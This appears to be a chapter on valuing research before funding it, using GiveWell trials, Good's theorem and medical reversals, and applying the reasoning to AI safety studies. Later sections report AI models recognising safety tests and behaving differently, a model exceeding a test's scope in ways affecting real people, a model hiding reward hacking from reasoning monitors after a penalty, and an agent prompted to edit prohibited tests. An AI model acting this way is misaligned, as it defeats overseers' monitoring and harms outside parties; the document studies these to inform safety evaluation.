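A trial of reading glasses shows how one funder has handled this. *London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine* (2024) explains why GiveWell, which recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar, supported a $4.8 million randomised trial in India and Kenya. GiveWell estimated that glasses for workers did 11 to 15 times as much good as giving cash directly to poor people, but it wasn't sure that results from tea pickers and other workers who rely on close vision would hold for people in general. It needed to know whether glasses would beat its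 other options, which it expected to be 8, 10 or 12 times as good as cash, depending on how much money it raised. It wasn't worried that the glasses would do harm. If they turned out to be 9 times as good as cash, they would still do a lot of good, but less than an alternative that was 10 times as good.

GiveWell thought that glasses would have to raise household consumption by about 3% to be worth funding in Bangladesh, so the researchers made the trial large enough to detect an effect of that size. A smaller trial might have convincingly detected a 10% increase, but it could have missed one close to 3%, where GiveWell's decision was hardest.

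In the calculation behind the grant, GiveWell considered the case where its other options were 10 times as good as cash. It gave a 20% chance that the trial would lead it to spend more on glasses, a 20% chance that it would spend less, and a 60% chance that nothing would change, which it valued at zero. About 70% of the trial's estimated value came from the chance to move money away from glasses, because GiveWell would probably have funded them without a trial. This value is a form of expected harm avoided, but the loss is measured against a better programme instead of against doing nothing. Many of the inputs were guesses, including that GiveWell would support the programme for ten years.

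### Results that nobody would act on

The adviser's help is worth nothing if the funder has firmly promised to scale the programme, and a partial commitment reduces its value in proportion. Suppose pressure from staff or partners meant that the funder of the 70/30 programme had only a 60% chance of stopping after bad news. Perfect information would then be worth 60% of 30 units, or 18.

Brown's *How does research affect philanthropy?* describes how GiveWell estimates a study's value by multiplying the money the study could redirect, the improvement from redirecting it, and the probability that the study changes GiveWell's mind. In Brown's example, a study could affect $100 million of spending over ten years and has a 30% chance of moving it from a programme 10 times as good as cash to one 11 times as good. If that chance were zero, the study would have no value, even with $100 million at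 stake.

GiveWell put $250,000 towards a trial of No Lean Season, a programme that encouraged seasonal migration for work, and acted on the disappointing result. The trial found no effect on migration in 2017 and an increase of 12 percentage points in 2018, compared with 22 to 40 points in earlier trials. GiveWell's estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness roughly halved and fell below its threshold. Brown says that without the trial, GiveWell would probably have directed $5 million a year to the programme.

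Many unanswered questions do not matter to a decision. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* found very little value in knowing exactly how cost-effective the cash charity GiveDirectly is when choosing between it and the other charities that GiveWell recommends. *Why shouldn't I collect more data?* (Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues, 2024) reports that analyses in fields such as conservation and fisheries frequently suggest that more data would not improve decisions much. It is still worth looking for the exceptions. In 2025 GiveWell made 18 grants, worth about $39 million, to gather information for future funding decisions.

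Before paying for a study, a funder can check whether it could change their decision by writing down which results would make them stop. If they can't name any, the study might still help someone else. GiveWell added 20% to the estimated value of the glasses trial because other funders and researchers might use the results.

### Good's theorem

If the advice is free, the adviser can't make the funder worse off on average, because the funder can still make the choice they would have made without it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that the same is true of any free evidence, however weak. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why it is better to act on a probability that is correct given more evidence than on one that is correct given less.

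Let e be a possible result of an experiment and P(e) its probability. Let E[a | e] be the expected value of option a for someone who has seen that result. Good's theorem is then

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ E[a | e] ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × E[a | e]

The left side is the average value the funder gets by seeing the result and then taking whichever option looks best. The right side is the average value they get by picking one option in advance and keeping it for every result. The left side can't be smaller, because the funder could still pick that same option after every result. It is larger unless one option is at least as good as any other after every possible result, in which case the two sides are equal. The formula for perfect information is the special case in which the result reveals V.

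Others saw this before Good. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, according to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024). Frank Ramsey had sketched a proof in the 1920s, in a note that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in Ramsey's papers in 1986.

The theorem needs several assumptions, and some of them can easily fail for AI safety. Gathering the evidence must take no money or time, so the theorem doesn't cover a study that delays an urgent programme, even if someone else pays for it. Gathering the evidence also must not spoil the options. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the example of a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and ruins it by lighting it to check.

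New information can also leave people worse off because of how others respond to it, which London and Mohseni credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971. A reassuring safety study could do this if it led a developer to deploy a system that it would otherwise have held back. Schwarz describes a stranger case in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. A psychologist predicts which of two boxes you will choose if you know nothing about them, and puts a dollar in that box. Someone then offers you a note that names the right box with 90% reliability. If you can count on the psychologist's prediction, choosing without reading the note gets you the dollar for certain, while following the note gets you 90 cents on average.

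The decision-maker also has to update their probabilities by Bayes's rule, as in the example of the warning sign, then choose the option with the highest expected value, and they have to know that they will do this. A laboratory that expects to mistake a clean result on a weak test for proof of safety might do better without the test.

Finally, Good assumed that people have exact probabilities. A funder who can only say that a programme's chance of helping is between 40% and 80% has what philosophers call imprecise probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not hold for such people under the plausible rules for how they should decide.

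Free evidence could hurt a cautious funder. Suppose a programme has exactly a 50% chance of doing 300 units of good and otherwise does 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 100 units, so the funder would scale it. Now suppose the funder can read a free report that shows whether "Does the programme help?" has the same answer as a second, unrelated yes-or-no question. The funder has no idea about the second question, so their probability of a yes could be anything from 0 to 100%. Whether the report shows that the answers match or differ, their probability that the programme helps could then also be anything from 0 to 100%. If they go by the worst probability in that range, they would now expect a loss of 100 units and drop the programme. They would do this whatever the report showed, so they have a reason not to read it.

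Bradley and Steele prefer decision rules that permit people to turn down free evidence over rules that sometimes require them to. Under the permissive rules, a funder with imprecise probabilities may still read the report, but Good's theorem no longer gives the funder a reason to.

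## Estimating what a real study would add

Real studies can be wrong. A laboratory test of the detector of scheming AI could miss a serious blind spot or seem to reveal one that isn't there, and the funder would have to act without knowing whether the result was right. A funder can still calculate what such a study is worth before paying for it. They list the possible results and the probability of each, update their beliefs on each result and pick the better choice given those beliefs. Then they average the values of those choices, weighted by the probabilities of the results, and subtract the value of choosing now without the study.

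Suppose a study of the 70/30 programme will have either a good or a bad result, and the result will be right 80% of the time whether the programme helps or harms. For 100 such programmes, the funder should expect:

| | Programme helps | Programme harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good result | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Bad result | 14 | 24 | 38 |

After a good result, the probability that the programme helps is 56 out of 62, or 90%, and scaling it is worth about 81 units. After a bad result, the probability is 14 out of 38, or 37%, and scaling is worth about −26 units, so the funder should drop it. The funder therefore has a 62% chance of getting 81 units and a 38% chance of getting 0, for an average of 50 units. Choosing now is worth 40 units, so the study is worth 10.

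In symbols, with e standing for a possible result,

Value of a study = Σₑ P(e) × max(E[V | e], 0) − max(E[V], 0)

This is the gap between the two sides of Good's theorem when the options are scaling and dropping.

Counting mistakes gives the same answer more quickly, because only a bad result changes what the funder does. In every 100 programmes, bad results lead the funder to stop 24 that would have done harm and 14 that would have done good. The net gain is 10 programmes at 100 units each, or an average of 10 units across all 100 programmes. At the earlier rate of 5 units per $1 million, the funder should pay up to $2 million for this study.

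### How accurate a study has to be

The value of the study falls quickly as it becomes less accurate:

| How often the study is right | Chance of helping after a good result | Chance of helping after a bad result | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 30 |
| 90% | 95% | 21% | 20 |
| 80% | 90% | 37% | 10 |
| 70% | 84% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 78% | 61% | 0 |

If a study is right 70% of the time, a bad result would lower the funder's probability that the intervention helps from 70% to 50%. That result is informative, but at 50% scaling and dropping are equally good, so the funder gains nothing by changing course. If the study is less accurate, scaling remains the better choice even after a bad result.

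When the possible gain and loss are equal, a study has to be right more often than the funder would be without it to be useful. A funder who scales every programme of this kind is already right 70% of the time. A funder who is 90% sure that a programme helps needs a study that is right more than 90% of the time, while at even odds any study that is right more than half the time has some value.

An overall accuracy figure can also hide how little work a study is doing. A reviewer who approved every proposal unread would be right about 70% of programmes like this one. It is more useful to ask how many harmful programmes the study would stop and how many helpful ones it would stop by mistake. For the 70/30 programme, the value is

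30 × (share of harmful programmes stopped) − 70 × (share of helpful programmes stopped)

or zero if that comes out negative. The warning sign that appeared in 20 of 30 harmful programmes and 7 of 70 helpful ones is worth 20 − 7, or 13 units.

Which of two studies is more useful can depend on the programme. For example, a sensitive test might flag 90% of harmful programmes but also 30% of helpful ones, while a strict test flags 50% of harmful programmes and 5% of helpful ones. For the original programme, the sensitive test is worth 6 units and the strict test 11.5, because the sensitive test's false alarms lose so much of the benefit. If the programme would instead do 300 units of harm when it fails, the sensitive test is worth 40 units and the strict test 21.5. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one study is at least as useful as another for every decision only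 if adding random noise to the first study's results could reproduce the second's. Neither of these tests is a noisier version of the other, so a funder can't rank them without knowing the stakes.

A less accurate study can still be useful when the choice between scaling and not scaling is close. In the version with 300 units of harm, where scaling has an expected value of −20, a study that is right only 60% of the time is worth 6 units. For the 51/49 project with 10,000 units at stake, a study that is right 52% of the time would be worth 100 units. But a study that is right 51% of the time would be worth nothing, so the funder would need to be sure of the study's accuracy to within a percentage point before relying on that figure.

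Studies that are worthless alone can be valuable together, as with the questions about the two possible flaws. Suppose the funder commissions two studies that are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If both have bad results, the probability that the programme helps drops to 30% and the funder should stop. The pair is worth 8.4 units, although either alone is worth nothing. But if both teams rely on the same faulty measure, the second study mostly repeats the first study's errors and adds little.

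### When a study removes only some of the uncertainty

A similar calculation works for the bell-shaped prior, such as the one for the programme with a best estimate m of 10 units and a standard deviation s of 50. A study would usually shift the best estimate and narrow the curve around it. Statisticians measure the narrowing by the fall in variance, which is the square of the standard deviation and is 2,500 before the study.

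If the study removes a share r of the variance, the funder can work out in advance how far their best estimate is likely to move. Seen from before the study, the new estimate follows a bell curve centred on 10 with a standard deviation of

t = s × √r

The value of the study then comes from the formula for perfect information with t in place of s:

Value of a study = t × φ(m/t) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/t)

If a study removes a quarter of the variance, t is 25 and m/t is 0.4. At 0.4, the standard normal curve has a height of 0.368 and an upper tail area of 0.345, so the study is worth 25 × 0.368 − 10 × 0.345, or about 5.8 units.

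| Share of variance removed | Standard deviation left | Chance that the study changes the decision | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 42% | 15.3 |
| 50% | 35 | 39% | 9.7 |
| 25% | 43 | 34% | 5.8 |
| 10% | 47 | 26% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 49.7 | 2% | 0.04 |

The bottom row describes a funder who is very unsure but has almost no reason to commission the study. Perfect information would be worth about $3 million to them, but this study is worth only about $8,500. It would typically move their best estimate by 5 units, and the estimate has to fall by more than 10 before dropping the programme would make sense. Even if it fell that far, it would usually end up just below zero, so dropping the programme would save little.

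The value of a study depends on how much uncertainty it would remove. The total uncertainty only sets an upper limit on that value, and the remaining uncertainty may concern effects that no study can measure. Someone who argues that we must research a question because it is so uncertain and important still needs to estimate how much of the uncertainty a particular study would remove.

A weak study is worth much more when the funder is undecided. If the best estimate were 0 instead of 10, the study that removes 1% of the variance would be worth 2 units, almost fifty times as much, because any change in the estimate would then settle the choice.

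Repetition can also help. If the study's errors are random, 33 independent studies of the same kind would together remove a quarter of the variance. They would be worth 5.8 units, about four times the sum of their separate values (1.4 units). But averaging doesn't remove an error that the studies share.

### What limits accuracy in AI research

Researchers can rarely observe the net effect of an AI safety programme in time for the decision. Instead they observe a proxy, something they can measure soon and hope moves with V. In the trial of No Lean Season, GiveWell could learn how many people had migrated, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a training method will prevent over the next 20 years.

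For the detector of scheming AI, a natural proxy is how many deliberately built deceptive models it catches. The detector might catch all of them and still miss deception that arises by accident in training. The count also doesn't measure whether a company would trust the detector too much, which was the part of the harm that depended on people.

With bell-shaped uncertainty, measuring a proxy can remove at most a share of the variance in V equal to the square of the correlation between the two. That limit is 25% for a correlation of 0.5 and 1% for a correlation of 0.1. Even a study that measures a weak proxy without error may therefore be worth only 0.04 units. Estimating the correlation from data would require many past programmes with known net effects, which are hard to find in AI safety, so the funder usually has to judge it from an argument about why the proxy should follow V.

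A staff survey at Anthropic illustrates the problem. In February 2026 the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development, and it cited a survey of how its employees used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems and companies' claims about them, reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was a problem, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

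METR recommended a bigger sample, which would reduce the survey's random error but would not correct for employees who misjudge how much the model speeds up their work. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and there were no public reports of the model automating any key field. The survey was unlikely to change the decision of someone who already had that evidence.

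Even good access to a company's data may not settle whether a proxy has reached a critical level. By November, METR had used extensive non-public data to review Anthropic's next assessment of the same risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A government that had promised to act when a company crossed such a threshold would have faced a dispute about whether to act, even though both sides agreed that the risk was low.

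#### Models that recognise a test

An AI system may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that a trial of reading glasses doesn't have. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a related worry about supervision outside tests. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

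Suppose the study that is right 80% of the time is a behavioural test of a new training method. It flags 80% of harmful methods and wrongly flags 20% of helpful ones. Now suppose that in half of the cases where the test would have exposed a harmful method, the model recognises the test and behaves well. The test then flags only 40% of harmful methods. If the false alarms don't change, the test's value falls from 10 units to nothing, because for every 100 methods tested it now stops 12 harmful ones and 14 helpful ones. If recognising the test also halves the false alarms, the test is still worth 5 units.

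The funder may not be able to tell which situation they are in. In one AISI test, the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while it had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated.

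Suppose a funder deciding whether to scale a type of safety training is 70% confident that it makes models safer, rather than only better at recognising tests. If a clean test result has a 90% chance of occurring under either explanation, the funder will still be at 70% after seeing one. To learn anything, they need a test that the two explanations predict differently, such as one in which the model can't tell that it isn't in ordinary use.

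Training can also make a previously reliable measure unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether their training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks. A method that teaches models to look safe will score well and also cause harm by falsely reassuring people. Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions. That would help a funder estimate the value of a test, which requires some idea of how often the test gives the wrong answer.

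Evidence from ordinary use partly avoids the problem. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage, it found some of the supporting claims weak, but several weeks of public use without a major incident made it more confident in the conclusion. But a few weeks of use can reveal only harm that happens quickly, that people notice, and that comes from the model they are using at the time.

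#### Results that may not carry over to stronger models

Most safety programmes aim to affect AI systems that don't exist yet, so researchers have to test the programmes on weaker systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Cotra thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk even over months, because nobody knows whether self-improving AI will suddenly become far more powerful.

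Suppose a test of the 70/30 programme is right 90% of the time about current models. If those were the models that mattered, the test would be worth 20 units. But the stronger models are the ones that matter, and the funder thinks there is a 60% chance that the finding will hold for them. If it doesn't, the result is no better than a coin toss. The test is then right 74% of the time overall (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%) and is worth 4 units. If the chance that the finding holds is only 50%, the test is right 70% of the time and is worth nothing.

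In that last case, the funder might do well to pay first for research on whether such findings carry over, for example by checking whether results from last year's models predicted the behaviour of this year's. If that research settled the question, there would be a 50% chance that the funder had a test worth 20 units and a 50% chance that they knew to ignore it. Although the test alone is worthless, the research and the test together would be worth 10 units.

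METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* shows how these problems combine. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. That reason stops applying once the models become more capable, and it is little evidence that the training works.

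Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. This is a serious criticism of a favourable result, because a clean assessment is informative only to the extent that a dangerous model would have failed it. Suppose an assessment comes out clean for 95% of helpful programmes and 90% of harmful ones. A clean assessment would raise the funder's probability that the programme helps from 70% to only 71%. A bad one would lower it to 54%. Scaling would still be favoured in both cases, so the assessment would not change the decision. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of its report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic required no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

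The funder should estimate the two error rates for the stronger models and real conditions they care about, where the rates will usually be higher than in the laboratory. Experiments on AI can still be useful, and some experiments on well-meant programmes have been accurate enough to reverse an earlier judgement.

### Which unknown to study first

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) works through an example of comparing unknowns. Gan models a company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

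A regulator wants to lower that risk by moving computing power into safety research. It will not let customers lose more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during those 18 months, and it will not delay any level of capability by more than 12 months. It also has to fix the shares before anyone knows how safety research works.

Gan represents that ignorance with 13 assumed "technologies", or versions of how safety research might work. One is the baseline. Nine others change a single feature:

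- Three of them set the productivity of safety research at a quarter, half or one and a half times the baseline, and another lets it rise as AI improves.
- One makes safety knowledge carry over only partly to stronger models.
- One makes progress depend on the total amount of computing power spent on safety instead of on its share.
- One adds capability spillover, so that each unit of safety computing also does a fifth as much for capability as a unit of capability research.
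- Two let some danger continue after the 18 months.

The remaining three combine several of these changes.

The regulator has no probabilities for the 13 technologies, so it can't calculate an expected value. Gan uses regret instead. For a given technology, the regret of a rule is the chance of catastrophe under that rule minus the lowest chance that a regulator who knew the technology could have achieved. The regulator picks the rule whose largest regret across the 13 is smallest. The rule must also stay within both limits, whichever technology is the true one.

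If customers can use all the freed computing power once the race to build stronger AI is over, this method leaves capability research at 50% and raises the safety share from 5% to 14.5%. The results for five of the technologies are:

| Technology | Risk at full speed | Risk under the fixed rule | Risk if the regulator had known | Regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.00% | 58.05% | 58.05% | 0 |
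| A quarter of baseline productivity | 97.92% | 96.75% | 96.75% | 0 |
| One and a half times baseline productivity | 51.11% | 30.71% | 30.71% | 0 |
| Capability spillover | 75.00% | 58.68% | 53.24% | 5.44 |
| Total computing power matters, with spillover | 59.22% | 36.18% | 30.28% | 5.90 |

Under the same rule, the risk is 31% if safety research is productive and 97% if it is weak. But learning which is true wouldn't help this regulator, because the best affordable rule is the same in both cases. The worst regret would stay at 5.90 points.

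Knowing whether computing used for safety research also advances capability cuts the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero. If it does advance capability, the extra safety work brings better models to customers sooner, so they lose less under the rule than the regulator had to assume. A regulator who knew about this spillover could require a larger share of computing for safety research, but without that knowledge has to keep the share smaller, because the larger one would break the limit on lost services if there were no spillover.

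The ranking holds when Gan changes other assumptions. If customers can't use any of the freed computing power, spillover still produces the worst regret, at 4.86 points, while the technologies without spillover produce at most 0.15. Across 12 variations in the other parameters, spillover produces between 7.2 and 10.7 points of regret, and the other unknowns produce at most 1.13.

The result concerns how much is lost by following a fixed rule. The rule's effect on risk never changes sign, since in all 13 technologies it leaves risk lower than at full speed, though sometimes only slightly. Learning about spillover shows the regulator how much more safety research it can allow, but never shows that the research was a mistake. The worry about spillover as a backfire pathway is different, because learning that the effect is large enough could lead a funder to drop a programme.

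Gan also assumes that the information is free and perfect. A real study of spillover would take money and time, and it could be wrong. If it wrongly found spillover, the regulator would choose a rule that costs customers more than the limit allows, and the regret figures leave out that loss. Regret also ignores probabilities, so spillover counts just as much when it is very unlikely. A regulator who otherwise believed in the baseline technology and gave spillover a 10% chance would expect to gain only about half a percentage point from knowing.

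The 13 technologies also leave out the case that would matter most to someone unsure whether the intervention helps or harms, in which safety research yields no knowledge at all. Gan proves elsewhere in the paper that moving computing power from capability research to safety research can then increase the risk, because slower progress means the world spends longer at each dangerous level of AI. A funder who takes that possibility seriously could have good reason to study the productivity of safety research first.

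## What trials and experiments have revealed about interventions thought to help

### Heart drugs that raised deaths

People who have frequent premature heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats very well, and many expected the drugs to save lives. *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* traces this use of one such drug, flecainide, to a 1983 study of 35 patients. A single injection suppressed every premature beat in every patient for at least an hour, with minimal side effects.

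The premature beats were a proxy for patients' survival, which was what doctors cared about. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new disturbances of the heart's rhythm, particularly in people with heart disease. So the drug might prevent fatal rhythms in some patients and cause them in others, and nobody could tell from these facts which effect was larger.

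The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to find out. Researchers randomly assigned heart attack patients to a placebo or to one of three drugs, which *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* lists as encainide, flecainide and moricizine. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the results for 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide and 743 who took a placebo. All 1,498 had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour.

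The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as patients on the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1.6 to 4.5. They were 3.6 times as likely to die of a disturbed heart rhythm (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9).

The drugs had suppressed the premature beats, as the 1983 study suggested they would. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* adds that rhythm disturbances and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart were about as common with the drugs as with the placebo, but killed more of the patients taking the drugs. A researcher who counted these events, which seem a better proxy than premature beats, could still have missed the harm. A second trial, which compared moricizine with a placebo, ended in 1992 because the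 drug group again had more deaths.

Doctors hadn't noticed the harm because heart attack survivors often die even when they take no drug, so a doctor can learn very little from their own patients. Suppose 4% of patients would die within ten months on a placebo and 10% would die on the drug. A doctor who gives the drug to 20 patients should expect two deaths, but about one in five doctors with 20 untreated patients would also see two or more. With 750 patients in each group, the expected numbers are 75 deaths on the drug and 30 on the placebo, a difference that is hard to miss.

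The result applies most directly to patients like those in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then avoided the drug in many other heart conditions without direct evidence that it did harm there. *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* cites a review of 348 patients' records that found no increase in deaths. That review is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because doctors may have given flecainide to the patients who looked safest. Still, a treatment can help some groups of patients and harm others, and a funder who assumes that a bad result holds in a different setting can end up rejecting a good programme.

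Trials have also corrected excessive caution. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* attributes the wide use of beta-blockers in heart failure to unexpected trial results.

### Prison visits for teenagers

In the 1970s prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began a programme to frighten teenagers away from crime. Inmates gave visiting teenagers an aggressive and often exaggerated account of prison life. A 1979 television documentary, "Scared Straight", followed 17 delinquents and found that 16 of them had stayed out of trouble for three months. The film claimed a 94% success rate, and over 30 states soon copied the programme.

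The film had no comparison group. Suppose 95% of similar teenagers would stay out of trouble for three months without visiting a prison. If the visit had no effect, there would be a 79% chance of a result at least as good as the film's. If the visit raised offending from 5% to 8%, the chance would still be 60%. The film therefore provided almost no evidence about the visit's effect, although it measured roughly the right outcome.

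*'Scared Straight' and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses research on health and social policy. It covers nine trials, carried out between 1967 and 1992 with 946 young people, that assigned participants randomly or nearly so to a prison visit or no treatment. Seven had usable official records of later offending. Across those seven combined, the programmes multiplied the odds of offending by 1.68 (confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36).

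An odds ratio of 1.68 means that the odds of offending rose by 68%, but the risk rose by less. If 40 of every 100 teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 53 would offend after one. When Petrosino and colleagues left out a trial with inadequate randomisation and another that had lost many participants, the ratio was still 1.68, though less precise.

The trials had less influence than the heart study. A randomised trial of the New Jersey programme, published in 1982, found no benefit and more arrests among the participants. In 2003 the governor of Illinois nevertheless signed a law requiring Chicago's schools to set up prison tours for pupils at risk of offending. Petrosino and colleagues suggest that the idea lasts because it fits the common belief in getting tough on crime, gives prisoners a way to contribute, and can be cheap, with one version costing less than a dollar per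 participant.

### Why such cases give no base rate for AI

The share of accepted medical practices that trials overturn is an unreliable prior probability that an AI safety programme does harm, because researchers don't choose what to test at random. Researchers ran the heart trial partly because earlier data had raised a concern. Suppose 100 of 1,000 practices are harmful. If researchers test the 100 most doubtful ones and find that 40 do harm, the harm rate among tested practices is 40%, while the rate among all 1,000 is 10%.

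Counts of reversals also mix treatments that hurt people with treatments that merely failed to beat a cheaper alternative, and they leave out practices that nobody can test. That omission may be minor in medicine, but many AI programmes address events that haven't happened, and the programmes hardest to test could be the ones most likely to backfire. The way the mistakes arose in these two cases does carry over to AI. Doctors trusted a proxy that moved in the right direction while deaths went up, and the film's makers assumed that what they saw was the effect of the visit.

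### A penalty on a model's written reasoning

Some AI interventions can produce a result within a single training run. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. Penalising a model whenever its reasoning reveals a shortcut might seem a good way to make it more honest.

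Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run at Google in which such a penalty was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But the model had not become more honest, since the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%.

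If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who watched only the words would have seen cheating appear to fall by more than half. As in the heart trial, the proxy improved while the underlying problem got worse.

In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% increase in signs of hacking, since a model can discover more shortcuts as ordinary training goes on.

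The run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. The direction of the effect is still a strong warning to anyone planning to use such a penalty on a larger scale. A developer who doubts that the result carries over can repeat the comparison on a bigger model.

An experiment like this is possible only after someone has built the right measure. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. A model with that ability could more easily keep things out of the reasoning developers read. Nobody knew about Gemini's ability when the model came out, because the test that reveals it didn't exist yet.

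### Randomising the review of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as looking up a customer's account and then cancelling an order. A company can have a stronger model review each step before the agent takes it. The review is meant to help, but the reviewer can also replace a correct action with a wrong one or send the agent off course.

People tend to review the difficult steps, so comparing reviewed and unreviewed steps from the past would be misleading. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, avoided this problem by choosing at random which steps to review. Each time the agent proposed to use one of its software tools, there was a 50% chance that the model GPT-6 Luna would review the proposal. Otherwise, the proposal went ahead unreviewed. Since an agent makes many such proposals in one task, a single run contributes many small experiments.

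One test measured whether reviewing an agent's steps helped it complete whole tasks in a simulated shop. When the agent was GPT-5 nano, reviews helped on average, both for steps that looked up information and for steps that changed the shop's records. Reviewing order cancellations and item changes clearly helped, but the interval for the effect of reviewing payment changes included zero. When the agent was Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing look-ups had an average effect close to zero, but reviewing those that retrieved account details helped.

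An average effect near zero is therefore a poor reason to drop an intervention. Suppose reviews raise the chance of success by 6 percentage points on half of an agent's steps and lower it by 4 points on the other half. Reviewing every step produces an average gain of 1 point. Reviewing only the steps where reviews help raises the average gain across all steps to 3 points and requires half as many reviews.

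A review changes what the agent does next, so the effect of a rule such as "review every cancellation" isn't the sum of the effects of single reviews. Sawarni and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the effects of nine such rules from the 2,280 randomised runs they already had. They then checked the model by trying each rule in 456 further runs. Both methods gave positive estimates for all nine rules, and the direct estimate fell inside the model's interval for eight of them. This is a useful check on a method that reused existing runs, but it covered only one agent in one simulated shop.

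The same design produced less certain results in a simulated phone, where the researchers divided the agent's actions into 49 overlapping groups. Reviewing actions in the group for times and calculations raised the agent's score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing the tool that builds a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). But even if reviews had no effect, two or three of the 49 intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals don't correct for this, and they recommend retesting promising cases in separate trials.

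Their last experiment randomised an attack instead of a safeguard. Qwen3.5 Flash worked on coding problems, some with contradictory tests. After a failed attempt, it received either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited. The message had almost no effect on rule-breaking (0.3 percentage points) when fewer than half of the tests passed, but raised it by 5.7 points when at least 80% but not all of them passed. The effect was 3.3 points after the first failure and 9.4 after the fifth, though the intervals around these estimates overlap a good deal.

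A company with limited money for supervision could use results like these to decide when to watch an agent most closely. But the agents were fairly small, and the tasks may be too easy for the best current models. Stronger agents might need less review or be vulnerable to different attacks. Success in a simulated shop is also more relevant to running a real shop than to preventing a catastrophe.

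### The dispute over learning from human feedback

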